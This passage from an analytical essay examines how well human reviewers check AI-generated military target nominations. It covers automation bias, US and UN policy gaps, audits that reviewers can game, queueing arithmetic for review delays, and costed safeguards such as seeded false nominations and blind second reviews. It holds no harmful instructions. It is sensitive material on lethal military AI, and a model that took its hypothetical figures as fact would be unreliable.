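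The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and its training material warned that the equipment could fail. Yet the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode a correct identification and killed nearly 300 people. Distrusting a machine does not make people cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues requires crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if it does not send the correct identification signal and time is short.

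This comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training can shape how people use similar tools, but weak evidence about which approach is safer. It rests on a few disasters in different wars, and Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is not evidence of what the crew had learned. Audits should examine orders and training as well as the reviewers. If every reviewer in a unit approves within five seconds, the unit's rules are a more likely cause than a shared lack of diligence.

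### What official texts ask for

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for training people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Drafts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also called for measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but any resulting rules might not cover software that only nominates targets.

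The main US policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, has a similar gap. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lawmakers are seeking limits on AI that generates target lists, and the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). A Senate panel has also approved rules on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

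A separate bipartisan bill from July 2026 would bar AI-enabled weapons from carrying out intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). The Patriot operators who confirmed wrong identifications were decision-makers in the loop. Without a test for "meaningful", such as a minimum catch rate, a reviewer who approves everything could satisfy such a rule.

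*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Neither the Declaration nor Directive 3000.09 calls on militaries to measure how many AI errors their reviewers catch. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat said that, given the urgency, such monitoring might not have been put in place.

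### Scrutiny by Congress

Members of Congress have asked for more information, so far mostly about Minab. On 13 July 2026, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike there (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Defense Department. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That warning agrees with the laboratory evidence, but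 only the department could have reported how its own reviewers perform.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The answers would be easier to judge if officials reported how many approvals analysts re-examined blind and how many of those turned out to be wrong. These audit figures would provide evidence of whether human approval works, while a statement that a person approves every target only describes the procedure.

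### Audits that teach self-protection

Reviewers who know what an audit measures may work to satisfy it. They can leave files open for longer, click through every image and write reasons that would suit any target. This would improve their audit records without increasing the share of wrong recommendations they catch.

Agreeing with the machine can also be the safest choice for a reviewer's career. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* observes that officials who follow an AI system can say they used a validated tool. A reviewer who rejects a nomination can cite only their own judgement if the target later attacks someone. Productivity targets add to the pressure to agree, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* links them to a shift from scrutiny to routine acceptance.

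An audit that punishes only wrongful approvals encourages reviewers to reject more nominations. If fear of punishment makes a reviewer treat a wrongful approval as a hundred times as bad as a wrongful rejection, when the commander considers it only ten times as bad, the reviewer will catch more false nominations but may reject about ten times as many valid ones. The commander should decide whether to make that trade, rather than have it arise as a side effect of the disciplinary system.

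The objection justifies designing audits carefully but not doing without them, because reviewers face pressure to agree with the machine even when no one audits them. Auditors should sample both approvals and rejections and judge each decision on what the reviewer could see. They should keep scores separate from discipline unless someone falsified a record or knowingly ignored a warning. American aviation has a precedent in a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own unintentional mistakes.

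Auditors also have careers to protect. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The White House was angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. A source told CNN that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat after Minab. An audit team that reports to the command whose targets it examines will face the same pressure, so it needs a superior outside that command and a legal duty to report. Such a team could sit in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, but the Trump administration has sought to close the center, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

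## What each measure costs in time and how to combine them

Every safeguard takes reviewers' time, delays nominations, or both. These costs are hard to compare because some are measured in seconds per nomination and others in extra staff, so the hypothetical example below puts them on one scale.

### A day with 1,000 nominations

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 nominations a day and spend three minutes on each. That takes 50 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Planting 42 seeds adds about 2 hours, a 30-second delay on every nomination adds about 8 hours, and a full second review adds 50 hours. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work raises paid hours from 50 to 75 without adding reviewing time.

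A fixed delay holds up every nomination, including the most urgent, while a parallel second review or an audit mostly takes staff time. Requesting a new satellite image takes little work, but the image may take a day to arrive.

An army with many analysts and little time should prefer parallel second reviews. If it has few analysts but can spare several days, it can wait for better evidence.

### How 30 seconds can become 37 minutes

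Nominations do not arrive evenly, so a short delay can cause a much longer one when reviewers are already busy. For one reviewer, the average time from a nomination's arrival to the decision is

1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

where the service rate is how many nominations the reviewer could handle in an hour. The formula assumes that nominations arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average.

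| Average review | Time to decision, 10 nominations an hour | Time to decision, 16 nominations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 12 minutes | Backlog grows without limit |

At 16 nominations an hour, the extra half minute raises the share of time the reviewer is busy from 80% to 93%, which leaves little time to clear a backlog after a rush. Breaks cause the same problem if nobody covers for the reviewer. A reviewer who rests for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work can handle only about 13 three-minute reviews an hour, fewer than the 16 that arrive.

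Sharing a queue reduces delays. If two reviewers share a queue that receives 32 nominations an hour, the average time to a decision is about 8 minutes with three-minute reviews and 27 minutes with the longer ones.

Uneven review times also lengthen the wait, as *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows with a more general formula. At 16 nominations an hour, the average time to a decision would be 28 minutes if every review took exactly 3.5 minutes. If 95% of reviews took three minutes and 5% took 13, the average review would still take 3.5 minutes, but the average time to a decision would rise to about 37 minutes because routine nominations would wait behind the long reviews.

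This is a drawback of selective friction, which concentrates checking on a few suspicious files. The army can avoid it by sending those files to a specialist for the extra ten minutes. If five reviewers shared one specialist, routine nominations would take about 9 minutes and suspicious ones about 29.

Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how much checking makes sense when reviewers are short of time. As the queue grows, the most efficient policy is to let more of the AI's output through unchecked and to spend less time checking the rest. A reviewer may therefore check less without trusting the software any more than before.

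In their model, each further minute of checking finds fewer errors, and some errors stay hidden however long the reviewer looks. If one in nine false nominations looks flawless on the screen, a reviewer who misses 20% of all false nominations after three minutes would, on the model's curve, miss 52% after one minute and 12% after six. This reviewer would catch far more errors in the third minute than in the sixth.

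The model describes office work, where a missed error leads to a complaint or a repair, so the team has a reason to catch it. A reviewer may never hear about a mistaken strike, so the temptation to hurry could be stronger in targeting.

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The American Maven Smart System has greatly reduced the labour needed to find targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to match the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold saving in time, but Probasco compares numbers of people. Matching the 2003 cell's output in an exercise also does not mean matching its catch rate.

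Much of the saving probably came from collecting data faster. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If that was true of the 2003 cell, its staff did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, which is still three times what 20 people could do.

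Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will help units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions and had no other work, each decision would get 72 seconds. Three minutes per decision would require 50 people.

Language models have widened the gap between how fast targets can be found and how fast people can check them. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that they raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Reviewing 5,000 targets for three minutes each would take 250 hours, which would require 21 people working 12-hour shifts. Manson also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

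### How fast the strikes on Iran came

American forces struck targets in Iran more slowly than Maven can process them. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives a total of just over 1,250 after two days, so the pace fell after the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and the 28 March edition gives more than 11,000.

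The total had passed 13,000 in 38 days by the ceasefire in April, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is about 340 a day, which would take 17 hours to review at three minutes each. The true workload was probably larger, since reviewers also handle nominations that never lead to a strike. Even so, ten-minute image comparisons for all 13,000 sites would have taken about 2,170 hours, little more than one person's working year, plus time to obtain the images and settle doubtful cases.

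The busiest day of the war was also the day with the most time to prepare. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, the Israeli army said that the United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand. Three people familiar with American vetting told the newspaper that older targets may still not have received an updated check. Another thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts. If they were right, there were too few analysts in the weeks before the war, and a longer review on the day would have been a poor substitute for more analysts earlier.

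Of the 13,000 targets, 4,000 were dynamic, meaning they appeared after aircraft were in the air. The other 9,000 (69%) were known earlier. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that American planners normally need 72 hours to prepare a day's air missions. A half-hour check fits easily into that schedule. *Beyond Targeting* also argues that AI could shorten the 72 hours and make air power more responsive. But if planners use all the time saved to fly sooner, they will remove the slack that now allows for checking.

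### Losing a target or striking the wrong one

Commanders have a serious argument against delay, because a rocket truck that drives away can fire on a city an hour later. People familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which would have saved lives on the American and Israeli side.

In the queue example, suppose trucks stay in place for 40 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. With one reviewer and 16 nominations an hour, 73% of the trucks would still be there when the decision came if reviews took three minutes, but only 43% would be if reviews took 3.5 minutes.

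Reviewing trucks first would more than make up for the loss. If trucks are rare, the reviewer would reach a decision about each truck in an average of about seven minutes, even with the longer reviews, and 85% of the trucks would still be there. An army worried about losing moving targets should therefore try moving them to the front of the queue before it shortens reviews.

The delay from a check can still outweigh its benefit. If 5% of nominated trucks are false and a five-minute check catches 60% of those, it prevents three mistaken strikes per 100 nominations. During those five minutes, about 11 valid trucks will leave. The check is worthwhile only if the commander considers striking a false target at least 3.7 times as bad as losing a valid one. The same check on buildings loses almost no valid targets, because buildings don't move.

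A mistaken strike also wastes a munition, and perhaps an aircraft's mission, while the real target survives. The United States had spent an estimated $22.3 billion on munitions in the war by 29 June, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). That total does not show how much was spent on false targets, but the pay of a few more analysts would be small by comparison.

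More strikes do not necessarily bring victory either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the conflict continued. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. This reply is strongest for fixed sites, because an exhausted list is little evidence about launchers that keep moving.

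### Tiers by risk and time

An army could match the checks to the danger of a mistake and the time available:

| Tier | Time available | Before approval | Before or after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike with a warning sign, such as old images or a school nearby | Hours to days | New image or other independent source, blind second review | Another look shortly before launch |
| Other planned strike | Hours to days | Check of dates and sources, judgement before seeing the label | Seeds, second review of a random sample |
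| Fleeting target | Minutes | Second sensor already in the area, second reviewer working in parallel | Audit of every strike |
| Self-defence | Seconds | Only the limits built into the system | Testing, exercises, review of every engagement |

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes a similar division. He would slow down deliberate strikes but relax some safeguards in missile defence. For lethal decisions, he recommends having different people find the target and authorise the strike, hiding the software's confidence until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and requiring a one-sentence reason. He accepts that these steps take people and time, and that staff under pressure will find ways around them. His article is an informed opinion and does not report a trial.

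The law supports the same conclusion. Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that commanders must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. Many more precautions are feasible when the target is a building that has been on file for ten years than when it is a missile in flight.

Decisions in the fastest tier are made in seconds, which leaves no time for careful review, but they can still be dangerous, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. The army therefore has to reduce the danger earlier, for example by limiting where and when the system may fire. Faster software may not help much. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that in nuclear early warning, where a missile may land within 30 minutes, the time spent verifying an AI system's alarm could cancel out the time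 the system saved.

Commanders could defeat the scheme by calling every target urgent. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as with an incoming missile, from induced scarcity, which comes from superiors who want people to keep pace with the machine. The tier should therefore depend on what the target can do, such as move or fire, not on when the commander wants the strike. Auditors could monitor the share of targets in the fast tiers. About 31% of targets in the Iran campaign were dynamic, so a unit that classed 80% as fleeting would need to explain why.

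If a check on a building is unfinished at the deadline, the nomination should stay unapproved. Otherwise, a commander could avoid any check by setting the deadline early enough. Keeping the files up to date in peacetime would make unfinished checks less common. Spending ten minutes a month on each of 9,000 fixed sites would take 1,500 hours a month, or the work of nine or ten full-time analysts.

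### The measures compared

The time requirements below apply to the hypothetical day of 1,000 nominations and 50 hours of reviewing. The evidence ratings are judgements about how well the evidence supports using each measure in targeting.

| Measure | Error addressed | Evidence | Added cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Habitual approval when errors are rare | Moderate, from search experiments and airports | 2 hours for 42 seeds | Reviewers learn to spot seeds, or a seed escapes |
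| Second source | Outdated or misleading files | Mostly cases such as Minab | 33 hours for ten minutes on a fifth of files, plus any wait for images | Both sources have the same origin |
| Blind second review | One reviewer's oversights | Moderate, mainly from medicine | 50 hours, or 10 for a fifth of files, plus settling disagreements | Both reviewers miss the same errors |
| Judging before seeing the label | Being led by the label | Mixed, from small experiments | Little, or 12.5 hours if 250 ordinary buildings are added | People defend their first answer |
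| Displays of confidence and evidence | Not knowing which nominations to doubt | Moderate, from simulators and laboratories | Up to 3 hours for a ten-second objection | Reviewers approve more without judging better |
| 30-second delay before the label | Hasty approval | Mixed | 8 hours | Reviewers wait without looking |
| Two-minute stop on 55 suspicious files | Skipped checks | Mixed, mainly from hospitals | 2 hours | Reviewers relax on all the other files |
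| Breaks | Tiredness | Little benefit in self-paced work | 25 paid hours | Nobody covers the empty seat |
| Replacing reviewers | Trust built up over months | Very weak | Training time | Newcomers know less about the area |
| Audits | Unknown kinds of error, bad rules | Sound statistics, mixed results on accountability | 1 hour for ten files | Nobody knows what the target really was |

Combining measures can take much less time than applying the strictest one to everything. Planting 42 seeds, stopping 55 suspicious files, auditing ten approvals and having a second person review the riskiest fifth would take about 18 hours, including time to settle disagreements. That is 36% more work, compared with at least 100% more for reviewing everything twice. A ten-minute image check on the same fifth would add 33 hours, so an army short of analysts might reserve it for buildings with the oldest files.

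### Which measures help or hinder each other

Seeds support most of the other measures by supplying feedback and a way to test whether a change works. Blind second reviews can double as audits. If a second person reviews ten randomly chosen approvals a day, the army will have audited 300 after a month.

Friction conflicts with quotas. A reviewer who must clear 20 nominations an hour has three minutes for each. If the software locks the screen for 30 seconds and the reviewer gains nothing from the wait, only two and a half minutes remain for review. On the curve used earlier, the reviewer would then miss 24% of false nominations instead of 20%. Amoroso and colleagues cite an Israeli source who said that superiors judged the targeting team by how many targets it generated. A unit judged that way should change its quota before it adds friction.

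Planting false nominations to test reviewers can weaken their justified trust in the software. The problem grows if the army also adds a program that argues against every nomination, because both measures push reviewers towards rejection. Commanders should introduce one measure at a time and track how often reviewers wrongly reject valid nominations as well as how often they catch the planted ones.

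Combining two measures helps less if both rely on the same clue. For example, a second review and an automatic stop that both depend on the date of the newest image might catch the same errors.

No combination of these checks can reveal a target or a doubt that the software never showed. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software filters out the alternatives and presents one building, which the commander can only approve or reject. He wants doctrine to require systems to show rival explanations and other possible targets. Armies would have to ask for such features when they buy the software. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request tools to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

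Some of the trials described earlier tested measures in pairs. Sweden's MASAI trial, which combined sorting by risk with selective second reading, is the best support for tiering. However, there may be no AI system that can score doubtful target files as well as that trial's system scored mammograms. The letter-search experiments paired planted targets with feedback, which added only a limited benefit.

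An army could test two measures at once by dividing reviewers into four groups that use one measure, the other, both or neither. For delayed labels and automatic stops, this test would need about 780 seeds in total to detect either measure raising the catch rate from 50% to 60%, which would take 19 days at 42 seeds a day. Detecting whether the two measures strengthen or weaken each other's effect by 10 percentage points would need four times as many seeds and take about 74 days, or longer if reviewers differ a lot in skill.
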